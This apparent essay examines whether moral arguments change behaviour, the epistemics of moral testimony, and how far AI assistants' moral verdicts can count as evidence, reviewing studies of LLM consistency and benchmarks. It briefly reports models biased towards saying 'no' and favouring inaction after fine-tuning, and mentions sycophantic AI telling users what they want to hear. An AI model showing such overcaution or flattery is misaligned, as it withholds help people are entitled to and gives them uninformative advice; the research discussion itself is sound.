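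Facts may be enough to produce a change of this size. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet benefits health. The share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%. They heard no argument about animals, although some may have eaten less meat for the sake of their own health.

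### Arguments for giving money away

Other researchers have tested arguments like the one Singer would put to Martin, who would rescue a drowning child but has never given to an aid charity. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments that compared philosophical arguments for giving with a story about a child whom donations had helped. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus that such stories raised donations but his team's arguments never did.

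Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman wondered whether they were just bad at writing arguments, so they offered a $1,000 prize for one that persuaded people to give more to charity. They received about a hundred entries, tested twenty of them on about 2,500 people, and then tested the best five again. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $10 bonus and decided, before knowing whether they had won, how much of it to donate. People who read one of the five arguments gave between $3.32 and $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 for people who read part of a school science textbook.

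Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They begin with trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children, and say that $25 can prevent a case of blindness. They then ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight. They argue that most would pay $25,000 or more if they could, and that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much. The opening is nearly all fact and the rest is nearly all moral argument, but no group read the opening alone, so the result doesn't show how much the moral argument added to the facts.

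Another finalist, Adriano Mannino, relied more on inference. He asked readers whether they would press a red button that gave them $10 and exposed four children to a serious risk of malaria. Most people would think this cruel. He then described a green button that would cost them $10 and protect four children, and argued that refusing to press it is very similar to pressing the red one. His readers gave $3.84, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences among the five arguments. But Mannino also told readers that $10 buys bed nets for four children, so his result does not isolate the effect of the moral reasoning either.

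Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, 2020) asked American adults how much they would give away if they won $100, and analysed 975 answers. Some people read a version of Singer's pond argument that also explained why evolution might have left us caring less about distant children. Others saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donors had helped.

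| Appeal | Mean donation out of $100 |
|---|---|
| None | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Aisha | $45.51 |
| Argument, then Aisha | $47.40 |
| Aisha, then argument | $43.94 |

The four appeals did not differ significantly from one another. The evidence that the argument worked better than making no appeal is fairly weak. Lindauer and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and their main result (p = 0.036) would have missed the usual significance threshold on a two-tailed test.

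The argument and the appeal about Aisha also open with the same paragraph, about children who lack safe water, food and health care, and about agencies that know how to help them. Nobody read that paragraph alone, so the pond and the photograph may each have added about the same amount to its effect, or neither may have added anything.

Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, came closest to separating the effects of facts and moral argument. One group read numerical results from a programme that gives cash to poor people, another read a Singer-style argument, and a third read a recipient's own story. All three gave more than a control group, with the story group giving the most and the facts group giving slightly more than the argument group. This suggests that people can be moved to give without any moral argument, but it does not show what the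 argument would have added for someone who had already read the facts.

In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Brodie, Schwitzgebel and colleagues used ninety of the contest entries and 8,982 readers to look for the features that made an argument effective. Arguments did better when they mentioned children, described what a donation would do, or stressed that a small sum brings a large benefit. Answering objections, appealing to the equal standing of persons, and citing experts predicted donations less well. Concrete facts seem to account for most of the arguments' effect.

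One of Schwitzgebel's preliminary analyses suggests otherwise. In *What types of argument convince people* (2024), he describes a kind of reasoning he finds in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, which extends our concern for someone near us to similar people far away. A graduate student found six entries that used this reasoning. Their readers gave $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for readers of the other entries. The two groups of entries differed in moral inference, but six is a very small sample, and one of the six also had most of the other features that seemed to increase giving.

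### People who have already made up their minds

In the donation experiments, people read the argument before they chose. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) instead asked people to decide a moral dilemma first. Participants then saw reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and decided again. Those who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but few in either group switched. Participants also tended to rate the reasons for their own choice as better.

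All participants knew the facts of the dilemma when they first decided, so this experiment comes closer than the others to testing moral considerations alone. But it measured decisions about imaginary cases, and people may defend a choice they have just made more stubbornly than a habit they have never thought about. Rehren (2020) asked people for the same moral judgements on separate occasions and found that reasons did not easily explain the changes in their answers.

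Professional ethicists have heard more moral arguments than almost anyone. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that they behaved no better than other professors across many measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and stealing library books. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that almost 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and about 20% of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in how much meat they said they ate.

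Nobody assigned these professors to their subjects at random, so we don't know how they would have behaved without philosophy. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings on professors with those on students. Ethicists may follow their colleagues' habits, whereas a class discussion can change students' ideas of what their peers do. Or the professors may have changed as undergraduates and settled since.

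### Small changes, uncertain causes

Most of the effects in these experiments were modest. Overall, students who discussed meat ethics bought meat in seven to nine fewer of every hundred larger purchases. Those in the second study who also saw the film bought it in about fourteen fewer. Readers of the best donation arguments gave away about one more dollar of every ten, but they would probably never have received that money.

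It is unclear how long such changes last. In the first class study, the effect did not appear to fade over several weeks. By the end of the year, Jalil and colleagues' students were eating about as much meat as before, but in 2023 the same researchers reported in *Nature Food* that a classroom talk on climate change had reduced meat purchases for three years. The donation experiments measured only a single choice, made minutes after reading. A teacher who commented on Schwitzgebel's post said that Singer's article had persuaded several of his students to give, but that the ones he followed up with had stopped after the course ended.

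It is also unclear how much of the change came through moral belief. In the first class study, students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical bought only slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.13). That is compatible with motivational internalism, which requires only that moral judgments bring some motivation. In Lindauer and colleagues' experiment, people who read the pond argument gave more than people who read nothing, but were not detectably more likely to say that they had a moral responsibility to help. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, give reasoning a larger role, at least in changing opinions. By contrast, the working paper *Cues, Attention and Charitable Giving* argues that appeals can redirect donations through what they bring to mind, even if they contain nothing new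 to donors.

Even factual appeals may not work by informing people. Vieira and colleagues showed some readers figures for a highly effective programme and showed others figures indicating almost no benefit, yet both groups donated about the same amount. If the readers had used the figures to judge how much good their money would do, the second group should have given less.

An argument can change what people do without being sound. The most successful of the ninety contest entries, whose readers gave $4.88, told them that $5 "can save a life" by buying one mosquito net. Lindauer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $3,340 for each malaria death prevented, so anyone who took $5 as the usual cost of saving a life was badly misled. *The Singer/Lindauer Entry Won! But Why?* (2020) objects that the winning entry succeeded by presenting blindness as a tragedy. An anonymous commenter on a repost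 of Schwitzgebel's results pointed out that one could hold the same contest for any action. Sound arguments can also fail to change what people do. Students who read Singer on charity were, if anything, less inclined afterwards to give up luxuries than those who read Rachels on meat, but this isn't evidence about whether Singer is right.

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether good arguments persuade people more than bad ones. Participants read a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, along with either a strong or a weak defence of the couple. The strong defence was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had ruled out in this case. The weak one was that the act added to the love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when the researchers made people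 take time to think before answering. This is some evidence that people respond to the quality of an argument if they stop to consider it. But the researchers decided which argument was strong, and that argument included a factual claim about evolution that the weak one lacked. They also measured what people thought of the couple rather than anything people did.

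## Is another person's moral verdict evidence?

Ana's friend wrote that eating pork is wrong and gave no reasons. Ana could have believed the friend about when the last train leaves and planned her evening around it, but many people find it odd to believe the claim about pork in the same way. Fletcher's *Moral Testimony* compares two such cases. Someone on holiday has tickets for a boxing match. A friend tells them that the stadium is on 21st Street, so they head there. The friend then says that watching boxing is morally wrong, so they turn back. Turning back on the friend's word seems strange, even though relying on the same friend for directions seems sensible.

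Moral testimony is someone's statement that an act is right or wrong, offered as a ground for believing it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it pure when it comes without reasons, as the message to Ana did. Ana defers if she accepts the verdict because of who gave it. She does not defer if the message only prompts her to think about pork and she then relies on her own reasons.

Pessimists think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions, and optimists think it is no worse than deferring about trains. Most pessimists don't claim that deferring is always a mistake. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp understands pessimism as the view that relying on moral testimony is bad in one respect, which other considerations could outweigh. So a pessimist can agree that the friend's verdict is evidence and still regret that Ana needs it.

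### How far the verdict should move her

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a degree of confidence, shows how strong the evidence is:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The odds that eating pork is wrong are the probability that it is wrong divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the friend would call it wrong if it were wrong, divided by the probability that she would call it wrong if it were permissible.

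Suppose Ana's credence that eating pork is wrong is 0.3, so her prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Her friend calls wrong acts wrong 80% of the time and permissible acts wrong 40% of the time. If the friend says eating pork is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so Ana's odds should double to about 0.86, which is a credence of about 0.46. She should still think it slightly more likely than not that eating pork is permissible. Because the friend so readily calls acts wrong, a verdict of "permissible" would have been stronger evidence, and should have cut Ana's credence to about 0.13.

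Now suppose Ana asks someone who always says what she wants to hear. That person would say the same thing about pork whether or not eating it was wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 0.3. An AI system that only told users what they wanted to hear would be equally uninformative.

An adviser who misses most wrongdoing can still provide strong evidence. Ana's uncle loves bacon and hardly ever condemns anything. Say he calls wrong acts wrong only 40% of the time, but permissible acts only 5% of the time. If he says that eating pork is wrong, the ratio is 8 and Ana's credence should rise to about 0.77. The number of advisers matters less than it seems to, because their opinions may not be independent. A second friend with the same record as the first would raise Ana's credence from 0.46 to about 0.63 if she had reached her opinion independently, but would add nothing if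 she had simply adopted the first friend's.

What Ana learns also depends on what her friend knows that she doesn't. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012) distinguishes several kinds of deference. Ana might really be deferring about ordinary facts, because her friend has seen the stalls or knows how much pigs can suffer. She might be relying on her friend to work out what Ana's own values imply, as a believer might ask a priest whether honouring one's parents allows a lie to spare their feelings. Or she might be taking on a value that doesn't derive from any she already has.

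Howell finds this last kind the most troubling. Only this kind requires us to decide whether moral facts are information, since the other two supply ordinary facts or better reasoning.

### Knowing that it is wrong without knowing why

Alison Hills thinks moral testimony can give Ana knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Hills explains this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating pork is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, and she can do the same in similar cases. If Ana has only the verdict and someone asks her about eggs from caged hens or wild boar shot in a forest, she has no reasons to work from and must write to her friend again. Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice and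 seldom by being told.

Hills values moral understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because it lets them act for the reasons that make an action right. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing, and his motives may be good, but he is not responding to the reasons that make it right. Hills therefore thinks a virtuous person will seldom rely on pure moral testimony, though she will happily discuss a problem with others. People with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

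It doesn't follow that Ana should ignore her friend. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields at best knowledge, but points out that this doesn't make people who disregard reliable testimony any better at understanding. Ana can accept that eating pork is wrong and then try to find out why, just as a student who has seen the answer in the back of the book can still work through the problem. Her friend could also have told her the reasons. *Moral testimony* (Hills 2019) allows for something like this by distinguishing passing on second-hand knowledge from a kind of teaching that gives learners first-hand knowledge.

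Howell doubts that a lack of understanding is the only problem with deferring to another's moral verdict. He imagines Google Morals, a phone app that answers moral questions. Urkel, who has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions, uses it to look up basic judgements, such as whether causing needless pain is bad. He can then explain and defend everything that follows from them. Ursula knows no theory and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks, even though Urkel has understanding in Hills's sense and she does not.

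### A belief cut off from the rest of a person

Howell's own explanation is that Urkel lacks virtue. A generous person reliably gives, is glad to give, and believes that giving is right, and these dispositions support one another. Someone can acquire the belief by deferring to another person without acquiring any of the other dispositions. Howell compares this to hearing from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. Someone indifferent to opera may reasonably believe the expert and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, Ana could believe her friend about pork and feel nothing about the sows.

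Howell also thinks that needing to ask can reveal a fault. Most people wouldn't think less of someone for not knowing the way from New York to Boston, but they would wonder about someone who had to ask whether suffering is bad. He thinks the fault is in the person rather than in the decision to defer, which is often the right one.

Hills replies that other ways of reaching a moral belief can leave people just as unmoved. Someone may simply see that helping the needy is right and not care very much. The cynic Patrick agreed that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but couldn't be bothered, and he would be no better if he had worked out his duty by himself. Hills adds that trusting a reliable person might be a first step towards virtue, with the feelings coming later.

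Andreas Mogensen's *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity* (2015) criticises the earlier accounts and instead traces the unease to an ideal of authenticity, on which a person's moral beliefs should express who they really are. Ana's view of what people owe to animals may well be part of who she is, but a train timetable is not. This would also explain a case of Howell's that doesn't involve trusting other people. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems strange for him to readopt the belief on that basis. He has no particular reason to suspect his former self of lying or incompetence, but the old belief may no longer be his in the sense that authenticity requires.

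The value of authenticity is uncertain, as Mogensen's title indicates. If Ana gives up pork on her friend's word and the friend's verdict is true, she avoids doing wrong even if her belief does not express her deepest self. A pessimist who appeals to authenticity has to explain why it should matter more than avoiding wrongdoing.

### Why the oddity troubles realists

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argues that this unease about moral deference is a problem for moral realism. People readily defer to geologists about the age of a rock, because geologists are better placed to discover it. If realists are right and some moral facts are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them. Realists therefore have to explain why deferring to those people seems stranger than deferring to geologists.

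This challenges realism more than it refutes it, and McGrath offers no definitive solution. Some of realism's rivals face the same challenge, since even the expressivist Allan Gibbard held that another person's finding a norm credible can count in favour of accepting it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that deferring on moral questions seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to an epistemic peer, meaning someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the oddity need not show anything special about moral facts. This explanation would also be compatible with the arithmetic above, because a peer's opinion can shift Ana's credence even when it would be odd for her to adopt that opinion outright.

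### In defence of asking a friend

Paulina Sliwa (2012) denies that there is a general problem with moral testimony. *In defense of moral testimony* begins with ordinary requests for advice. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. A girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each asks someone whose judgement they trust, and nobody finds this disturbing.

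The couple and the girl have good reasons to ask someone else. The couple would save money if the request were fair, and the girl does not want to think badly of her friends, so all of them may be biased. Further reflection might only give the bias more time to affect their judgment. Some people also judge certain matters better because they have had more practice, just as a doctor who has looked at many X-rays can tell a shadow from a tumour. Hills describes a similar case from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it, and Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why.

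Sliwa then explains why asking for moral advice looks so bad in other cases. Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. It disturbs us that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he should ask. In another case, a woman always consults her mother so that she can blame her mother if things go wrong. She is avoiding responsibility, and this would be just as bad in a laboratory assistant who let a colleague interpret all the data for the same reason.

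The remaining case is close to Ana's. In an example from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor enjoys meat, realises that it raises moral questions, and accepts a reliable friend's word that eating it is wrong. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor shouldn't do this, but thinks the reason is that eating meat is morally controversial. If Eleanor had asked a different friend, equally thoughtful and usually as reliable, she might have formed the opposite belief. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet is in the same position if experts disagree about it.

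In Ana's calculation, the figures of 80% and 40% describe how her friend judges acts in general. If thoughtful people would divide over pork in about the same way whether or not eating it was wrong, the likelihood ratio for this verdict is close to 1, however good the friend is on other subjects. That is a serious reason for Ana to change her view less than the calculation suggested. The reason is weaker if much of the disagreement comes from people who don't want to give up pork, since Ana could then discount their opinions and give more weight to those of people with nothing to gain.

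David Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that people morally ought to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and so must sometimes defer to someone who is more likely to be right. Suppose a hospital manager has to make 100 decisions about which of two patients to treat first. She would decide 70 fairly on her own and 90 by following a colleague's advice. If she insists on using her own judgement, she can expect to wrong 20 more patients. They could reasonably complain that she had put her moral independence above their fair treatment.

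Pessimists such as Howell can agree that the manager should follow the advice, but add that it would be even better if she could see for herself what fairness required. Enoch also thinks there is something "fishy" about moral deference. He points out that the emotions we connect with moral judgements respond to what makes an act wrong, such as a patient's pain, rather than to its wrongness as such, so a judgement that rests only on an expert's word can seem cold. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much Ana loses by acting on trust than about what she should do.

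### Who could be a moral expert?

Enoch's argument matters in practice only if some people are better at moral judgement than others and can be identified. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers are good candidates. They have practice in detecting bad arguments, they understand moral concepts and theories, and they can spend all day thinking about problems that other people must fit around their work. In 2011, David Archard denied that this makes them experts, because they build their theories on common-sense morality and test them against it, and everyone else has command of it too.

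Archard's argument is not decisive, because people who start from the same place can differ in how well they reason from it. But Singer's argument needs evidence that philosophical training improves moral judgement. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* examines the claim that this training makes philosophers' intuitions more reliable. Defenders of the claim often compare philosophers with mathematicians and physicists. The finding that the order in which cases are presented sways ethicists about as much as other people does little to support that comparison. Hospitals nevertheless employ clinical ethicists, and according to the podcast episode *Are there moral experts*, doctors consult them much as they would consult a cardiologist.

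Even if there are moral experts, a non-expert has to recognise them. Ana can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window the next day. McGrath, whom Sliwa quotes, argues that there is no comparable check on moral judgement. Ana would have to answer hard moral questions herself to find out how often her friend answers them correctly. So it seems that she either can't establish her friend's reliability or doesn't need her friend's answers.

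Suppose Ana scores her moral advisers by how often they agree with her. Each question has two possible answers, and Ana answers 70% of them correctly. A wise friend answers 90% correctly, and her mistakes are independent of Ana's. They agree when both are right (63%) or both are wrong (3%), so the friend scores 66%. A cousin who shares all of Ana's opinions scores 100% but is right only 70% of the time, so Ana's test would lead her to the worse adviser.

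Howell and Sliwa both think that the problem is real but not special to morality. Hardly anyone can check a leading physicist's track record, so people rely on what others say about the physicist's reliability. Sliwa observes that nobody can test other people's eyesight without using their own senses at some point. She adds that the lack of an independent check would also prevent Ana from establishing her own reliability, so it gives her no reason to prefer her own judgement to her friend's. Ana only needs reason to think that her friend is reliable about this question, not that her friend is right about everything.

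These replies show that Ana can sometimes have good grounds for trust. Howell suggests that she could test her friend on matters she can judge herself and then rely on her about others. She could also ask whether the friend knows the facts, has thought about both sides, and ever reaches conclusions that are inconvenient for the friend herself. But physicists can check their claims with instruments and predictions, even if Ana cannot read the results, and it is not clear that moral philosophers have anything equivalent. Ana's figures of 80% and 40% are bound to be rough guesses, and her friend's track record on broken promises may be a poor guide to how reliable she is about eating pork.

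### What a verdict can do for a preference

Suppose the friend is right about pork and Ana has good enough grounds to trust her. Then the verdict can help Ana avoid doing wrong, if she wants to, even if it does not convince her that eating pork is wrong. If she would rather go without pork than run more than a 40% risk of acting wrongly, she will choose a different dinner when her probability that eating pork is wrong rises from 30% to 46%.

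The verdict may give her a true belief without changing her liking for pork or her indifference to sows. She could not learn from it what matters about the sows, so it gives her little that could lead her to care about them for their own sake.

A friend who said more might do better. Sliwa's *Changing Minds and Hearts* describes Sara, who has left her job to look after two toddlers and feels guilty about resenting her husband's demands in the evening. A friend remarks that he isn't the only one working, because Sara works all day too. Sara then sees her days differently. She stops feeling guilty and starts to feel that her husband takes her for granted. Sliwa counts this as moral testimony because Sara trusts her friend's judgement about how to look at the situation. The testimony changes her feelings as well as her beliefs. Sliwa allows that such advice can also mislead by drawing attention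 to the wrong things.

Ana's friend could similarly have asked her to think of a sow as she thinks of a dog shut in a hot car. That might have changed what Ana wanted for its own sake, and it would have given her a comparison to examine for herself.

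## Are AI systems reliable enough for their moral verdicts to be evidence?

Suppose Ana's meal-planning assistant tells her that buying pork is wrong. As with her friend's message, how much this should change her mind depends on how much more likely the assistant would be to say so if buying pork were wrong than if it were permissible. Researchers have run many tests of AI moral advice since 2020, but most measured other things, such as how highly people rate the advice or how well the reasoning covers a list of points that a good answer should include. Neither result shows how often the verdicts are true. Nobody can measure that directly on questions like Ana's, because people disagree about the correct answers.

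### Advice that people rate highly

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with columns by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those by university students.

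The raters may have been responding to style, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about the 2024 result. GPT-4o may also have learned from some of the columns it was compared with, since a few appeared before its training data ended. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with both problems by using twenty columns that appeared after GPT-4's release and giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Readers who saw the two pieces of advice without labels chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. A small panel of clergy and academics chose it 55.5% of the time, which could easily be chance.

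In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human expert before seeing any advice. Among those who read both pieces of advice with labels, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels.

A moral Turing test measures whether people can tell a machine's moral judgements from a person's. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), published in PLOS One in August, reports one in which 153 people read answers by people and AI models to moral dilemmas and everyday questions. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for its successor. They agreed with the successor's answers more than with people's in dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. But they agreed less with any answer they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. Both models belonged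 to the GPT-3.5 family, which was several generations out of date when the results were published.

People's approval is a poor guide to whether an AI's moral verdicts are true, because people tend to call moral advice correct when it matches what they already think. For the same reason, Ana could not find her best adviser by counting how often each agreed with her. Some researchers check instead whether a model's answers match average opinion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but clearly differed in 52 of the situations. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the model could reproduce what people think, which is a non-normative fact.

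### Opposite answers to the same question

Researchers can detect some errors without knowing the right answers. If an assistant gives opposite answers to two versions of the same question, one of the answers must be wrong. If this happens in a share *f* of such pairs, then:

*highest possible accuracy = 1 − f/2*

An assistant that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs can be right at most 90% of the time. This is only an upper limit, since a perfectly consistent assistant could be wrong about everything.

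In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. An assistant contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in this way, and that people did not. The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

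The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. The last experiment may matter more for current systems because it examined how the biases arise. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the team compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developer had trained further to be a good chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from the developer's efforts to make the model behave well.

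Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum and had another model rewrite them. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided who was at fault. Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as expected from asking the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. If the retellings left everything morally relevant in place, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so at most about 88% of the verdicts could have been right.

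That condition may not quite hold. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. But people who describe their own conduct also reveal how they feel about it, and a retelling in the third person can lose those feelings. Verdicts also changed most often in ambiguous cases, where a careful human judge might waver too.

The effect of the instructions is harder to excuse, because whether the narrator was at fault cannot depend on how the prompt is arranged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sometimes asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, and the verdicts agreed across such formats only 67.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough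 to change the verdicts.

Human advisers also fail tests of this kind. Professional ethicists rated two trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they saw them, yet few people would conclude that an ethicist's opinion is worthless. These findings give Ana a reason to ask the assistant her question in several ways and to give less weight to a verdict that changes.

### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

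An assistant can also give consistent verdicts but justify them with reasons that played no part in reaching them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected more than 600 responses. They sorted the responses using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal ethical principles at stage 6. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The models used much the same elevated language for every dilemma.

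Some models produced justifications based on universal principles but made choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of someone following social expectations. This mismatch was largest in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and smallest in large models trained to reason at length. Across all the models, reasons and choices were still strongly associated.

This is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people at any stage can defend either choice in his dilemmas, so a choice probably has no stage of its own that the reasons could contradict. There is also no obvious reason why a model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy should talk like an average adult. But because the language is uniform, Ana should not take an assistant's fluent appeal to dignity or rights as a sign that it has taken the details of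 her case into account.

### Grading the reasoning

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025) to grade moral reasoning itself. For the benchmark, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses to 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might be that the response mentions harm to a certain person, or that it recommends something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. Another AI model marks the responses, and a response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative one.

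GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other leading models of 2025 fell well short of full marks, and a model's results in mathematics or coding did not predict how well it would do. To check that the criteria were fair, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, and the two sets scored about the same. That is good in a test of reasoning, but it means a high score is no evidence that the model reached the right conclusion.

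In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought the low scores reflected the test more than the models. The experts had listed considerations, while the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't include every consideration. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to list criteria too, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the experts had listed, although its essays on the same dilemmas scored only 71. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific to be fair and had them rewritten in more general terms. All 13 models then scored much higher, and their average rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

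| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too pessimistic, but the new ones are hard to interpret. The rewritten criteria are more general, which makes them easier to meet. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved them, and both were among the models being scored. The most puzzling result is that Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did as well as models that far surpass it at nearly everything else. The likelier explanation seems to be that the test mainly rewards mentioning the right considerations, which even a small model can do, and barely measures the more difficult task of weighing them, though moral reasoning may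 simply be easy for language models. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot fully test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in any of these studies, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The biases seen in 2025 may have persisted, changed or disappeared in the assistants people now use.

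### Assessing reasons instead of answers

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models between 2020 and 2025. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd-workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, and different ways of combining their opinions into one standard give different results.

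Snoswell and colleagues propose that we expect models to be reasonable, as we expect of one another. A reasonable adviser's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, and it can justify them with adequate reasons. It also treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. The reasons it gives must be the ones its verdict depends on, and none of the 69 papers had investigated whether they are. Snoswell and colleagues also want researchers to stop giving models dilemmas that list the morally relevant facts. Such a list has done "99% of the work" for the model, whereas a real adviser has to notice those facts among everything else. Ana's assistant, for example, sees a shopping list that includes bacon but doesn't mention sows.

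A moral realist can accept this way of testing models but reject one of the reasons for it. Disagreement among reasonable people shows that we have no answer key, but there may still be a true answer. If both answers about buying pork are within the acceptable range, an assistant that condemns it and one that permits it can both pass. Ana would then know that her assistant reasons respectably, but not whether its verdict is more likely to be true than the other assistant's.

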